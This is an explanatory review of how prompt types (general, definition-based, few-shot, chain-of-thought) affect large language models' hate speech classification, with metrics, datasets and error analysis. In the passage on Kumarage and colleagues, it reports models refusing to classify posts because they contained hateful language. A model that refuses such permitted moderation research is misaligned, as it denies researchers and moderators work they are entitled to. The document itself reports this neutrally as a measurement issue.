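# Prompting strategies for hate speech classification with large language models

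## What is a model asked to do when it is prompted to classify hate speech?

Hate speech classification means deciding whether a piece of text, usually a social media post, attacks people for belonging to a group. Platforms use it to find posts that their moderators should review or remove, and social scientists use it to measure how much hate circulates online. For years the standard tool was a small program that researchers trained on thousands of hand-labelled posts. With a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, someone instead writes the question in ordinary language, adds the post, and takes the model's reply as the label. The question and post together are the prompt.

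Four types of prompt recur in the research. A general prompt asks only whether the post is hate speech. A definition-based prompt also states what counts as hate speech. A few-shot prompt includes a handful of other posts with their correct labels, and a chain-of-thought prompt asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. For all four types, researchers score the model by comparing its labels with those that human annotators gave the same posts. A high score therefore means that the model agrees with those annotators, who worked from a particular idea of what hate speech is.

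### Whose definition?

Definitions of hate speech differ a good deal, and criminal law usually uses a narrow one. Britain, Canada and France prohibit speech that targets minority groups in a way that could promote violence or disorder, while the US First Amendment protects most of it. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) thought a definition limited to threats and incitement would miss too much, so in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* they also counted language that expresses hatred towards a group or aims to humiliate or insult its members.

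A second boundary separates hate speech from language that is merely offensive, such as swearing, quoted rap lyrics or crude banter. In one study, at least three people labeled each of about 25,000 tweets containing a term from a list of hate speech vocabulary. By majority vote, 5% of the tweets were labeled hate speech and 76% were labeled offensive only. A classifier that treats the two as one category would label most of these tweets hateful.

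In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) analyzed 20 definitions from research papers, platform rules, the United Nations, the European Union and two chatbots, and found 14 recurring elements. In their taxonomy, language is offensive when it contains malevolent content aimed at a person or group. It is hate speech when the attack is also based on inherent characteristics that the speaker attributes to the group and its members. Hate speech is therefore one kind of offensive language. For example, adding the name of an ethnic group after "You" turns the insult "You make me sick" into hate speech.

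Even people who accept that distinction disagree about which groups count. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a suite of test sentences, labels "Death to all capitalists" as non-hateful because capitalists are not a protected group. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a sample of one day's tweets, labels "Greens are vermin" as hateful because it counts political groups as targets. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) compares the definitions behind four English datasets and finds a similar conflict. The definition for one dataset, Dynamic, excludes attacks on people solely for being male, white or heterosexual, whereas HateCheck's covers sex, race and sexual orientation without that exception. If a model gives the same answer to such an attack whichever dataset it is tested on, it will be marked wrong on one of them. This is the obvious reason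 to put a definition in the prompt, though whether doing so works has to be tested.

Often there is no clear definition of hate speech to put in the prompt. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets in 36 languages. The makers of 23 reported no definition, 71 borrowed one, and 41 wrote their own. Annotators who share a definition still disagree about individual posts, and most dataset makers reduce their votes to a single label, commonly by simple majority. The makers of nine datasets discarded the posts on which annotators disagreed, which probably leaves an easier test than real moderation. The source of the labels also matters. *Explain the Flag* (2026) describes a relabelling of existing datasets under a new definition. More posts were positive under the original Greek labels than under the new ones, which is expected because that dataset's makers had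 been collecting offensive speech.

### From a prompt to a label

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again until the reply is complete. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, may follow a question with more questions. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow instructions, so after a prompt that ends "Answer Yes or No", it assigns most of the probability to those two words. The researcher's program then records "Yes" as hateful and "No" as non-hateful.

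Models don't always reply in the format the prompt asks for. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate* (Kumarage, Bhattacharjee and Garland, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and two small open models in autumn 2023 with a prompt that asked for Yes or No and no explanation. Sometimes the models explained themselves anyway, and the researchers sorted those replies by hand. Sometimes a model declined to process the text because it contained hateful language, and the researchers recorded the refusal as "hateful". That is a reasonable guess for most refusals, but a bad one for a post that quotes hate speech in order to condemn it. GPT-3.5 and the small Llama 2 model both made many errors on such posts, and some of those errors may come from counting refusals as "hateful" rather than from the model misjudging the post.

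One way to avoid the problem is to skip the written reply and compare the model's probabilities for the permitted answers. This method always returns a usable label, but it leaves no room for reasoning before the answer. Paschalides and colleagues included a tool that works this way in their tests. Output is also partly random when software samples the next token instead of always taking the most likely one. *Digital Guardians* (2025), a comparison of moderation tools on German newspaper comments, notes that most of the systems it compared could give different answers to the same comment on repeated runs.

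### One post in four prompts

The invented post "A family of immigrants has moved in next door, so lock up your bikes" contains no slur or threat. The reader has to infer the insult, which makes the post a mild case of implicit hate speech. The prompts below are modeled on the templates that *An Investigation of Large Language Models for Real-World Hate Speech Detection* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used to compare the four types of prompt. Bold type marks what each one adds to the general prompt.

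The general prompt is the bare question:

> Is this comment hate speech? Answer Yes or No. Comment: "A family of immigrants has moved in next door, so lock up your bikes." Answer:

The definition-based prompt adds a sentence about what counts:

> Is this comment hate speech? **Hate speech is language that attacks or demeans people because of a trait such as religion, national origin, sex or disability.** Answer Yes or No. Comment: "A family of immigrants has moved in next door, so lock up your bikes." Answer:

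The few-shot prompt drops the definition and shows solved cases:

> Is this comment hate speech? Answer Yes or No. **Comment: "Nobody should rent a flat to people of that religion." Answer: Yes. Comment: "My landlord is a useless idiot." Answer: No.** Comment: "A family of immigrants has moved in next door, so lock up your bikes." Answer:

The chain-of-thought prompt shows the same cases with a reason before each label:

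> Is this comment hate speech? Answer Yes or No. **Comment: "Nobody should rent a flat to people of that religion." Answer: The comment calls for shutting people out of housing because of their faith, so Yes. Comment: "My landlord is a useless idiot." Answer: The comment insults one man and mentions no group, so No.** Comment: "A family of immigrants has moved in next door, so lock up your bikes." Answer:

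The additions to the prompt have different effects. The definition includes national origin but doesn't specify whether an insinuation is an attack. The solved cases show that insulting one person is not enough to make a post hate speech, but the hateful case is blunt and may be a poor guide to a subtle one. The reasons lead the model to write a similar reason for the new post, perhaps that the joke assumes immigrants steal. The model then predicts its label from text that includes this reason.

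Some chain-of-thought prompts contain no solved cases, only a line such as "Think step by step before you answer." These are zero-shot prompts, like the general and definition-based prompts, because they contain no labelled examples. Guo and colleagues put ten labelled posts, five hateful and five not, into their few-shot prompt, and used the same ten with reasons attached in their chain-of-thought prompt. A difference in results between those two prompts therefore reflects the reasons, while a difference between the chain-of-thought prompt and the general prompt could come from the reasons, the examples or both.

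### Counting the mistakes

In one of their tests Guo and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the general prompt and 600 tweets about the 2020 US election, of which 59 were hateful. Their published scores are consistent with these counts:

| | Model answered Yes | Model answered No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, according to annotators | 14 | 45 | 59 |
| Not hateful, according to annotators | 12 | 529 | 541 |

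Accuracy is the share of all posts that the model got right. The model got 543 of 600 tweets right, or about 91%, but a program that answered "No" to everything would get 541 right, only two fewer.

Precision and recall show the problem. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, here 14 of 26, or 0.54. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the model flagged, here 14 of 59, or 0.24. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which stays close to the lower figure and is 0.33 here.

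F1 can also be calculated with non-hateful as the positive class, which gives 0.95 here. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the class scores, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. It is 0.64 here, and 0.47 for the program that always answers "No". Averages that weight each class by its size can hide poor performance on a rare class. Davidson and colleagues reported an overall F1 of 0.90 for a classifier with a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 0.61 on hate speech.

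Conversely, when most of a test set is hateful, as in HateCheck, a model can get a high F1 on the hateful class even if it flags too many sentences. Flagging every sentence in HateCheck would earn an F1 of 0.82 on the hateful class but a macro F1 of only 0.41. The Llama 2 model that Kumarage and colleagues tested scored 0.89 on the hateful class but 0.63 on the non-hateful class, because it wrongly flagged more than half of the non-hateful sentences.

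Macro F1 still depends on how common hate is in the test, because precision does. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On a test that is half hateful, its precision is 95%. Tonneau and colleagues found that on average only 0.7% of tweets on an ordinary day were hateful, and at that rate the same classifier's precision is about 11%. They also measured average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. Across the models they tested, it was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random day's tweets. Those were 2024 systems, and the language models among them were small, but any model's precision depends on how common hate is.

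### The two usual tests

Comparisons of prompts often use the same two datasets. One is *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), which contains 20,148 real posts from Twitter and from Gab, a lightly moderated social network, collected using lists of terms common in hateful and offensive posts. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. The majority label was hateful for 5,935 posts, offensive for 5,480 and normal for 7,814, while all three workers chose different labels for the remaining 919. Agreement was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

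The labels are open to dispute. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers checked 597 test posts on which a classifier's output differed from the HateXplain label. They found 335 of them problematic, including posts labeled "normal" that demeaned people for their identity. Because they checked only these posts, the result doesn't estimate the error rate across the dataset. But 335 posts are 17% of the whole test sample, which is a good reason not to read much into a gap of two or three points between prompts.

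"HateXplain scores" can also come from quite different tasks. Guo and colleagues used 1,000 hateful and 1,000 normal posts and left out the offensive ones, which removes the hardest boundary. Paschalides and colleagues kept the offensive posts and counted them as non-hateful. They also ran the three-way version, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, a 2026 model, labelled 42% of the offensive posts as hate.

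Röttger and colleagues wrote the 3,728 short English sentences in HateCheck themselves instead of collecting real posts. They first reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 staff at organisations that deal with online hate. The sentences are divided into 29 groups, called functional tests, each for one ability. Eighteen groups cover forms of hate, such as threats, slurs or deliberate misspellings, and eleven cover harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" or a complaint that quotes an abusive remark. About 69% of the sentences are hateful. The labels are far cleaner than HateXplain's because at least four of five annotators had to agree with each one.

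HateCheck's focus on clear cases makes it a narrow test. Its sentences are short, and it deliberately excludes contested material such as humour. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only that a model lacks a particular weakness. A later version, *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), applies the approach to ten languages.

### The usual rival, and two kinds of scarcity

Researchers normally compare a prompted model with a fine-tuned encoder, a smaller language model such as BERT whose weights they adjust on labelled posts until it reproduces the annotators' decisions. The encoder is fast and cheap to run, and it is hard to beat on posts like those it was trained on. In the tests by Paschalides and colleagues, a compact version of BERT scored a macro F1 of at least 0.80 on each dataset that had supplied its training posts, including HateXplain. GPT-6 Sol, with a definition in the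 prompt and no training on the dataset, reached 0.78 on HateXplain. But after training on HateXplain, the encoder scored only 0.33 on HateCheck, where GPT-6 Sol scored 0.98. The encoder had presumably learned the habits of one group of annotators and the features of one kind of post.

The encoder's other weakness is that it needs many labeled examples. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, describe this as a cold start problem. When new slang or a new kind of abuse appears, moderators cannot label examples fast enough to train the encoder. They add that running a large model on every post is often too slow and too expensive for a big platform, so encoders will probably stay in use.

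Labelled posts can be scarce in any language, including English, when the rule or the form of abuse is new. Chinese has an enormous amount of digital text, yet Guo and colleagues describe the Chinese sexism dataset they used, published in 2022, as the first of its kind. Prompting eases this shortage because a general prompt needs no labelled posts and a few-shot prompt needs perhaps ten, although someone still has to label a few hundred more to test the prompt.

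A shortage of pre-training text is a different problem. If a model was trained on very little text in a language, it may not understand a post, let alone what the post insinuates, and it is not clear that rewording the prompt would help. Researchers call a language low-resource if it has either problem, and the two often occur together. English dominates the datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, with Italian and German a distant second and third, so many languages also have little data for measuring how well a prompt works.

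## How do the four prompts rank when they are tested side by side?

Guo and colleagues compared all four prompts directly by giving GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, the same 2,000 HateXplain posts with each prompt. Half the posts were normal, and the hateful half had 200 posts each on race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and a miscellaneous category. The chain-of-thought prompt ranked first with an F1 of 0.87 on the hateful class, followed by the general prompt at 0.82, the definition-based prompt at 0.81 and the few-shot prompt at 0.79.

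The ranking varies across datasets. When the same researchers tested Chinese posts, different prompts came first and last, and tests on other data have produced still other rankings. The kinds of error behind the scores are more informative than the ranking.

### Which mistakes separate the prompts?

Guo and colleagues published precision and recall without the underlying counts, but the counts are easy to recover. With 1,000 hateful posts, the general prompt's recall of 0.95 means that the model caught 950. Its precision of 0.72 means that those 950 were 72% of everything it flagged. It must therefore have flagged about 1,320 posts, roughly 370 of them normal. The same arithmetic for the other prompts, rounded to the nearest ten, gives this:

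| Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 | Hateful posts missed | Normal posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 50 | 370 |
| Definition-based | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 50 | 390 |
| Few-shot | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 30 | 480 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 50 | 240 |

The model caught nearly all the hate speech with every prompt, but the number of false alarms varied. It wrongly flagged almost half of the normal posts with the few-shot prompt and just under a quarter with the chain-of-thought prompt.

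Macro F1, calculated from the same counts, ranges from about 0.73 for the few-shot prompt to about 0.85 for the chain-of-thought prompt, a spread of 12 points instead of 8.

The difference would be even larger on a platform. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 tweets are hateful. At the false alarm rates in this test, the model would flag about 2,400 harmless tweets with the chain-of-thought prompt and 4,700 with the few-shot prompt. The real numbers would presumably be lower, since even the normal posts in HateXplain came from keyword searches and are harder to classify than most. Still, both prompts would produce too many false alarms for the model to remove posts automatically.

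Over-flagging persists in newer models. In the October 2026 tests by Paschalides and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna caught 94% of the hateful posts in HateXplain, but only 49% of the posts it flagged were hateful. GPT-6 Sol was more balanced, catching 78% of the hateful posts, and 64% of the posts it flagged were hateful. Both models had a definition in the prompt. Their test was also harder than GPT-3.5 Turbo's because it included the offensive posts that Guo and colleagues had left out.

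All four prompts beat the two fine-tuned encoders that Guo and colleagues used for comparison, which had F1 scores of 0.66 and 0.76. The lower-scoring encoder may have been a weak baseline. It was a BERT model, and 0.66 is surprisingly low for one both trained and tested on HateXplain. The compact BERT that Paschalides and colleagues trained reached a macro F1 of at least 0.80 on HateXplain with the offensive posts left in.

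### The order changes on Chinese posts

Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 comments from the Chinese platform Sina Weibo, half of them sexist, taken from the SWSR dataset. The last column below shows the accuracy that their precision and recall imply for a test set with 500 posts in each class, a figure that is not in their paper.

| Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 | Reported accuracy | Implied accuracy |
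|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Definition-based | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Few-shot | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

Two of the reported accuracies are inconsistent with the other figures. With the chain-of-thought prompt, the model caught about 105 of the 500 sexist comments. Even if it had classified every harmless comment correctly, its accuracy would have been only 0.61, not the reported 0.64. The general prompt could reach 0.68 only with no false alarms, but its precision of 0.73 implies about 67.

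The accuracies for the definition-based and few-shot prompts do fit a balanced test set, and all four F1 scores agree with their precision and recall. The most likely explanation is an error in two numbers. This matters a little because the general prompt ranks first by reported accuracy, but the few-shot prompt ranks first by implied accuracy. None of the four results is impressive, since a program that gave the same answer to every comment would have an accuracy of 0.50.

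The model also made different kinds of errors in each language, flagging far too many English posts and missing most of the sexism in the Chinese ones. Guo and colleagues suggest that the reasoning failed to capture linguistic and cultural factors, or that reasoning steps written in English interfered with how the model classified Chinese comments.

Both are plausible, but the Chinese test differed from the English one in subject as well as language. HateXplain covers many kinds of hate, whereas SWSR covers only sexism. The researchers also ran the general prompt on CallMeSexist, a set of 1,000 English tweets, 429 of them sexist. Its recall was 0.31, slightly lower than the 0.36 in Chinese. GPT-3.5 Turbo was evidently poor at recognising what annotators call sexism in either language. Nobody tested the other three prompts on the English sexism tweets, so the drop with chain-of-thought could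 come from the language, the subject or both.

In both languages, the chain-of-thought prompt made the model flag fewer posts than the general prompt did (about 1,190 instead of 1,320 in English, and about 120 instead of 250 in Chinese), while the few-shot prompt made it flag slightly more. Flagging fewer posts reduces false alarms but can miss more hate speech, so a prompt's rank may depend on which error the model was already making more often. This doesn't fully explain the results, because recall in English barely fell with the chain-of-thought prompt.

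### What the winning prompt contained

The chain-of-thought prompt was the few-shot prompt with reasons added, so the fairest way to judge the reasons is to compare those two. The reasons look more useful in that comparison than in the headline scores. Adding ten examples to the general prompt caused about 110 more false alarms, but including reasons with the examples then removed about 240.

Three members of the team wrote the reasons by working through a formal definition of hate speech, starting with who the target is and ending with the disparaging words. The ten reasons therefore also gave the model information about what counts as hate speech. Part of the gain could come from that information, because Guo and colleagues did not test a prompt that combined the definition with plain examples. They also did not test a request to reason without any examples. Their result supports giving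 this model worked answers, but it doesn't show whether simply asking for reasoning would have had the same effect.

The few-shot prompt came last, even though its ten examples came from HateXplain, the dataset that also supplied the English test posts. Those examples should have helped, since they reflect the habits of the annotators whose labels the model had to match. The researchers reasonably suspect that ten randomly chosen posts were too few to represent so many kinds of hate. A different ten might also have given a different score.

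The comparison used only GPT-3.5 Turbo because researchers had limited access to GPT-4 in 2023, so even then the ranking did not cover the strongest model available.

### How large a gap could be luck?

A test set is a sample. Had the researchers drawn another 2,000 posts from the same source, every score would have come out slightly different. For a score that is a simple share of posts, such as accuracy, the usual 95% margin of error is

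1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the score and n is the number of posts. For an accuracy of 0.79 on 2,000 posts, this gives 1.8 percentage points either way. A difference between two scores has two sources of luck, so its margin is larger by a factor of √2, or about 2.5 points. With 200 posts and an accuracy of 0.55, the margin is about 7 points for one score and 10 for a difference.

These margins are somewhat too wide when both prompts are tested on the same posts, because an unusually hard batch lowers both scores. The margin then depends on how often one prompt leads to a right answer and the other to a wrong one. If that happens on a fifth of the posts, the margin for a difference in accuracy is about 2 points with 2,000 posts and 6 with 200.

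Working this out properly requires the answers to each post, which Paschalides and colleagues had for their own tests. They resampled each test set 10,000 times, recalculated the difference between two conditions on the same texts, and widened the intervals to account for the number of comparisons. Only summary scores are available for the older studies, so the wider margins are safer to use.

F1 is not a simple proportion, but a similar calculation on the recovered counts gives a margin of error of just under 2 points for the difference between two prompts on the 2,000 HateXplain posts. The chain-of-thought prompt beats the general prompt by 5 points, which is well outside that margin. The few-shot prompt's deficit of about 3 points is also outside the margin, though not by much. The general and definition-based prompts differ by a single point, well within the margin, so the test gives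 no reason to prefer either.

On the 1,000 Chinese comments, the margin of error for a difference in F1 is about 6 points. The chain-of-thought prompt clearly ranked last, 10 points behind the definition-based prompt and further behind the other two. The few-shot prompt led the general prompt by 7 points, just over the margin. The general prompt's 4-point lead over the definition-based prompt is within the margin.

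This analysis accounts only for chance in the choice of test posts. It does not account for the choice of the ten examples, the exact wording of the prompts, or the disputed labels in HateXplain, which are reason enough to distrust the 3-point gap.

### Three models on 200 German posts

A German comparison from 2025 seems to tell a different story about examples. Ludwig and Altmann, in *Munich_Z@GermEval Shared Task 2025*, tested prompts for a competition in which teams sorted tweets by how they attacked Germany's democratic order. "Subversive" tweets call for the violent overthrow of the government, "agitation" covers propaganda and banned symbols, "criticism" is lawful, and "nothing" is everything else. This is a neighbouring task rather than hate speech classification itself. The researchers used three open models, Microsoft's Phi-4, Cohere's Command R+ and Alibaba's Qwen3, on 50 posts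 from each class. The macro F1 scores were:

| Prompt | Phi-4 | Command R+ | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions only | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Definitions and a request to think step by step | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Definitions and eight examples | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

With definitions alone, Command R+ did hardly better than random guessing, which scored 0.29. A prescribed-step prompt, which split the task into three yes-or-no questions, scored between 0.44 and 0.49.

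The eight German examples each gave written reasons leading up to the label, so they resemble the chain-of-thought prompt that Guo and colleagues used rather than their few-shot prompt. This may explain why examples appeared to help here but hurt in the English test. Examples with reasons did well in both studies, but Ludwig and Altmann did not test examples without reasons. They also had no general prompt, so it is unclear from their scores whether the definitions helped. Even their definitions-only prompt asked the model to explain its choice briefly, so it differs less from step-by-step reasoning than the names suggest.

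The margin of error for a difference between two prompts is about 10 points, so Command R+ clearly gained from both additions. Phi-4 gained 12 points from the request to reason and 9 from the examples, while Qwen3 gained 10 and 14, so some of these gains are borderline on their own. It is encouraging that all six changes were improvements, although the three models were tested on the same 200 posts, so their results are not independent. The gaps between reasoning and examples are at most 4 points, which is too small to show which helps more.

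The definitions-only scores are inconsistent, though. Ludwig and Altmann also report the share of posts that the models classified correctly, averaged over all three models. Because the classes are the same size, this share should match average recall. The two figures agree to within a point for every prompt except definitions-only, where average recall is 0.37 and the share correct is 0.49. If 0.49 is right, reasoning and examples each added about 6 points of recall instead of 18, and a 6-point gain could easily be chance on a test this small.

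Some posts were misclassified by every combination of model and prompt. One was "Someone should shoot him!", which the annotators had labelled "nothing" because the threat was not clearly aimed at the state. The definitions imply that label, but a model has to follow them quite literally to reach it.

### The competition winner took a different test

Ludwig and Altmann compare their best score of 0.57 with the competition winner's 0.71 and conclude that prompting open models is not enough. The conclusion holds up, but the two scores come from different data. The organisers, Felser, Spranger and Siegel (2025), report in *Overview of the GermEval 2025 Shared Task on Harmful Content Detection* that the winner scored 0.71 on the official test set of 3,194 posts. About 84% of these were labelled "nothing", and only 25 posts were subversive.

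The Munich team submitted its own runs on that test set after the deadline, and they scored between 0.33 and 0.38. The real gap was therefore at least 33 points, not 14. The organisers' baseline, a simple classifier based on word and phrase counts, scored higher than the Munich runs, at 0.47. The winning system combined three fine-tuned versions of BERT.

False alarms again explain much of the drop. On the 200 balanced posts, the models recognised roughly 60% of the "nothing" posts. At that rate, they would put more than 1,000 of the official test's 2,690 "nothing" posts into the other three classes, which contain only 504 real cases. The published scores fit this explanation. One late run had a recall of 0.56, about the same as the better prompts on the balanced posts, but its precision was 0.37 instead of about 0.6. Over-flagging lowers precision less on a balanced test, so the prompt that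 scores best there may not be the best choice for an ordinary stream of posts.

*Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes the language-model system that won the next edition of this competition. The system combined the votes of nine classifiers, which differed in language model, training method and the classes they covered, rather than relying on a single prompt. It scored 0.72 on the democratic-order task.

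### A small model and implicit hate

In *What's in a phrase?*, a master's thesis at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, Im (2025) adapted several of these prompts to implicit hate speech. The test set contained 4,126 tweets from accounts linked to American hate groups, which annotators had labelled as not hateful (2,658), implicit hate (1,250) or explicit hate (218). Im used Qwen2-7B, a small open model from 2024, and limited its replies to five tokens, so there was no chain-of-thought condition.

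| Prompt | Macro F1, three classes | Harmless tweets flagged (of 2,658) | Hateful tweets missed (of 1,468) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.25 | 1,943 | 60 |
| Definition-based | 0.26 | 2,027 | 34 |
| One example per class | 0.32 | 1,534 | 135 |
| Eight examples per class | 0.43 | 897 | 400 |
| Eight examples per class, plus a list of types of implicit hate | 0.46 | 1,046 | 308 |

The definitions again made almost no difference to the overall score, though they made the model flag slightly more tweets, both harmful and harmless. The examples produced a large gain, far beyond sampling error, by cutting false alarms by more than half. However, they also increased the number of hateful tweets the model missed from 60 to 400. A moderator who wants to catch as much hate as possible might reasonably prefer the general prompt, despite its much lower score.

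Macro F1 is low partly because the model confuses the two hateful classes. With the general prompt, it labeled 1,010 of the 1,250 implicit tweets as explicit. If explicit and implicit hate count as one class, macro F1 becomes about 0.50 for the general prompt and 0.68 with eight examples per class. The list of types then no longer helps, at 0.67. So the list mainly helped the model separate explicit from implicit hate, which a platform may not need to do.

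The examples had the opposite effect on false alarms from what Guo and colleagues saw. Several differences could explain this. Im used 24 examples instead of ten and picked them by hand to be typical of their class instead of drawing them at random. Qwen2-7B also had much more room to improve, since it flagged 73% of the harmless tweets with the general prompt. The prompts with examples ended in a more forceful reminder of the three permitted labels, so the examples were not the only change. None of the prompts came near a fine-tuned BERT model, which scored 0.64.

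Other researchers could not get examples to help. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) presents a model with 4 billion parameters fine-tuned for hate speech tasks and compares it with the untuned version under a zero-shot prompt only, because the researchers could not write a few-shot prompt that performed as well. They give no scores for these attempts, so the size of the gap is unknown.

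### Eleven prompts in Danish

The broadest of the 2026 comparisons also found no stable order, and no type of prompt was best across the models. Adl Zarabi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried eleven prompts on Danish posts from Facebook and Reddit, each with and without eight examples. The prompts included a bare question, a definition and a checklist of rules. The four models, from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families, had between 7 and 9 billion parameters and dated from 2024.

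This comparison properly tests only three of the four prompt types. With its chain-of-thought prompt, the model gives the label before the explanation, so the explanation can't influence the label, as Adl Zarabi and colleagues acknowledge.

They also checked how often each model failed to give a usable answer, because their software counted every such reply as "not offensive". Gemma's reply was unusable 41% of the time with the bare question but only 2% with the definition. If Gemma scores better with a definition, it may be because it answers in the right format more often, not because it is any better at recognizing offensive language.

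The balanced test sets contained only 85 or 255 posts, depending on how the researchers split the data. The margin of error for a difference in accuracy is about 15 points with 85 posts and 9 points with 255. Eleven prompts and four models make 44 combinations before adding examples, and the best of 44 noisy scores will usually overstate that prompt's accuracy.

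## Does a definition in the prompt help?

Adding a definition barely changed the score in tests by Guo and colleagues and by Im. Models may ignore definitions, or a definition may fix some mistakes and cause about as many others. A platform would want to know which, since it may care much more about one kind of mistake than the other.

Including a definition may help because datasets and platforms define hate speech differently. Without one, even a capable model has to guess which standard applies.

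A definition may be unnecessary because the model was trained on a great deal of text about hate speech and may already have an adequate concept of it. Definitions are also more abstract than the posts the model has to classify, such as the joke about locking up the bikes. At worst, adding a definition leads the model to misclassify a post it would otherwise have got right.

If the prompt defines hate speech more narrowly than the annotators did, a model that follows the prompt will score lower for doing so. Most experiments vary the definition but keep the same labels, so a lower score doesn't always mean worse behaviour.

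### Definitions assembled from parts

Melis and colleagues ran the most systematic test. They wrote one piece of text for each of the 14 elements in their taxonomy and combined these pieces into definitions, so two definitions that share an element also share its wording. They left out references to laws, as well as examples, which would have made the prompts few-shot.

The shortest definition covers only what the researchers' taxonomy counts as offensive language, and the base definition adds the link to group characteristics that makes it hate speech. The researchers first tried fuller descriptions of the form of communication, the target and the malevolent content. They then took the best-scoring version for each model and dataset and added a list of characteristics such as race and religion, along with different combinations of three clauses. These clauses covered the harm hate speech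 can do, the fact that hate can be implicit, and an exception for attacks on a person's personality, ideas or opinions.

The researchers made 17 definitions of hate speech. They also tested each dataset's own definition and a prompt with no definition. They used three small open models: Meta's Llama-3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Google's Flan-T5-XL (about 3 billion).

The three test sets were HateCheck, Learning from the Worst, which contains difficult posts that people wrote to expose a classifier's weaknesses, and Measuring Hate Speech, which contains real social media comments. Each had 3,901 texts, 68% of them hateful. These are the macro F1 scores, multiplied by 100:

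| Test set | Model | No definition | Dataset's own definition | Best of the 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | Llama-3 | 84.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| HateCheck | Mistral | 78.6 | 75.1 | 81.7 |
| HateCheck | Flan-T5 | 72.2 | 76.0 | 76.3 |
| Learning from the Worst | Llama-3 | 72.1 | 73.9 | 74.2 |
| Learning from the Worst | Mistral | 56.1 | 53.8 | 62.2 |
| Learning from the Worst | Flan-T5 | 61.0 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
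| Measuring Hate Speech | Llama-3 | 75.9 | 74.2 | 74.7 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Mistral | 79.1 | 77.1 | 78.2 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Flan-T5 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 75.5 |

The margin of error for a difference on test sets of this size is about 2 points. By that standard, the dataset's own definition produced one clear gain (Flan-T5 on HateCheck) and two clear losses (Llama-3 and Mistral on HateCheck). The other differences were close to the margin or within it. This is surprising because the dataset's own definition is supposed to describe how its labels were assigned. HateCheck's definition names three pieces of equality law, which may not help an 8-billion-parameter model much.

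The last column looks better partly because it shows the best of 17 scores, but a few of the gains are too large to dismiss. Mistral gained 6 points on Learning from the Worst with a definition that named implicit hate and likely harms. On the real comments, even the best definition moved the score by only about 1 point in either direction. A poor choice could do more harm there, as when the short definition of offensive language cut Llama-3's score from 75.9 to 69.1.

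In the first round, longer definitions tended to raise Flan-T5's scores and lower Mistral's. But the definition that worked best for Mistral on HateCheck was longer than any it was given in the first round, so a definition's content must matter more than its length.

Phrasing matters too. Llama-3 scored 74.2 with the definition that came with Measuring Hate Speech and 70.7 with the base definition, although the two contain nearly the same elements. That gap is as large as the effect of many of the clauses. Melis and colleagues tried only one wording of each element, so any claim that a particular element helps calls for caution.

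The base definition also made Flan-T5's answers more consistent. The researchers ran every prompt three times with random sampling switched on. With the definition, the share of sentences given the same answer all three times rose from 70% to 75% on HateCheck and from 58% to 66% on Learning from the Worst. Some of Flan-T5's improvement may therefore come from steadier answers rather than better recognition of hate speech. The gain might be smaller with sampling turned off, as is usual for classification.

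### What does a single clause change?

With no definition, Llama-3 flagged too many harmless HateCheck sentences, while Mistral missed too much hate. Adding a definition generally made Llama-3 flag even more sentences and Mistral even fewer, which helps to explain why their scores so often fell.

Some clauses pushed the other way. Melis and colleagues sorted the HateCheck sentences into broad groups and published Mistral's error rate on each:

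| HateCheck sentences | No definition | With implicit-hate clause | With exceptions clause | With both clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless but easily mistaken for hate | 34.8% | 28.4% | 23.3% | 26.0% |
| Hateful, with disguised spelling | 20.8% | 19.8% | 29.2% | 24.2% |
| Hateful, but phrased indirectly | 18.8% | 15.7% | 27.1% | 21.8% |

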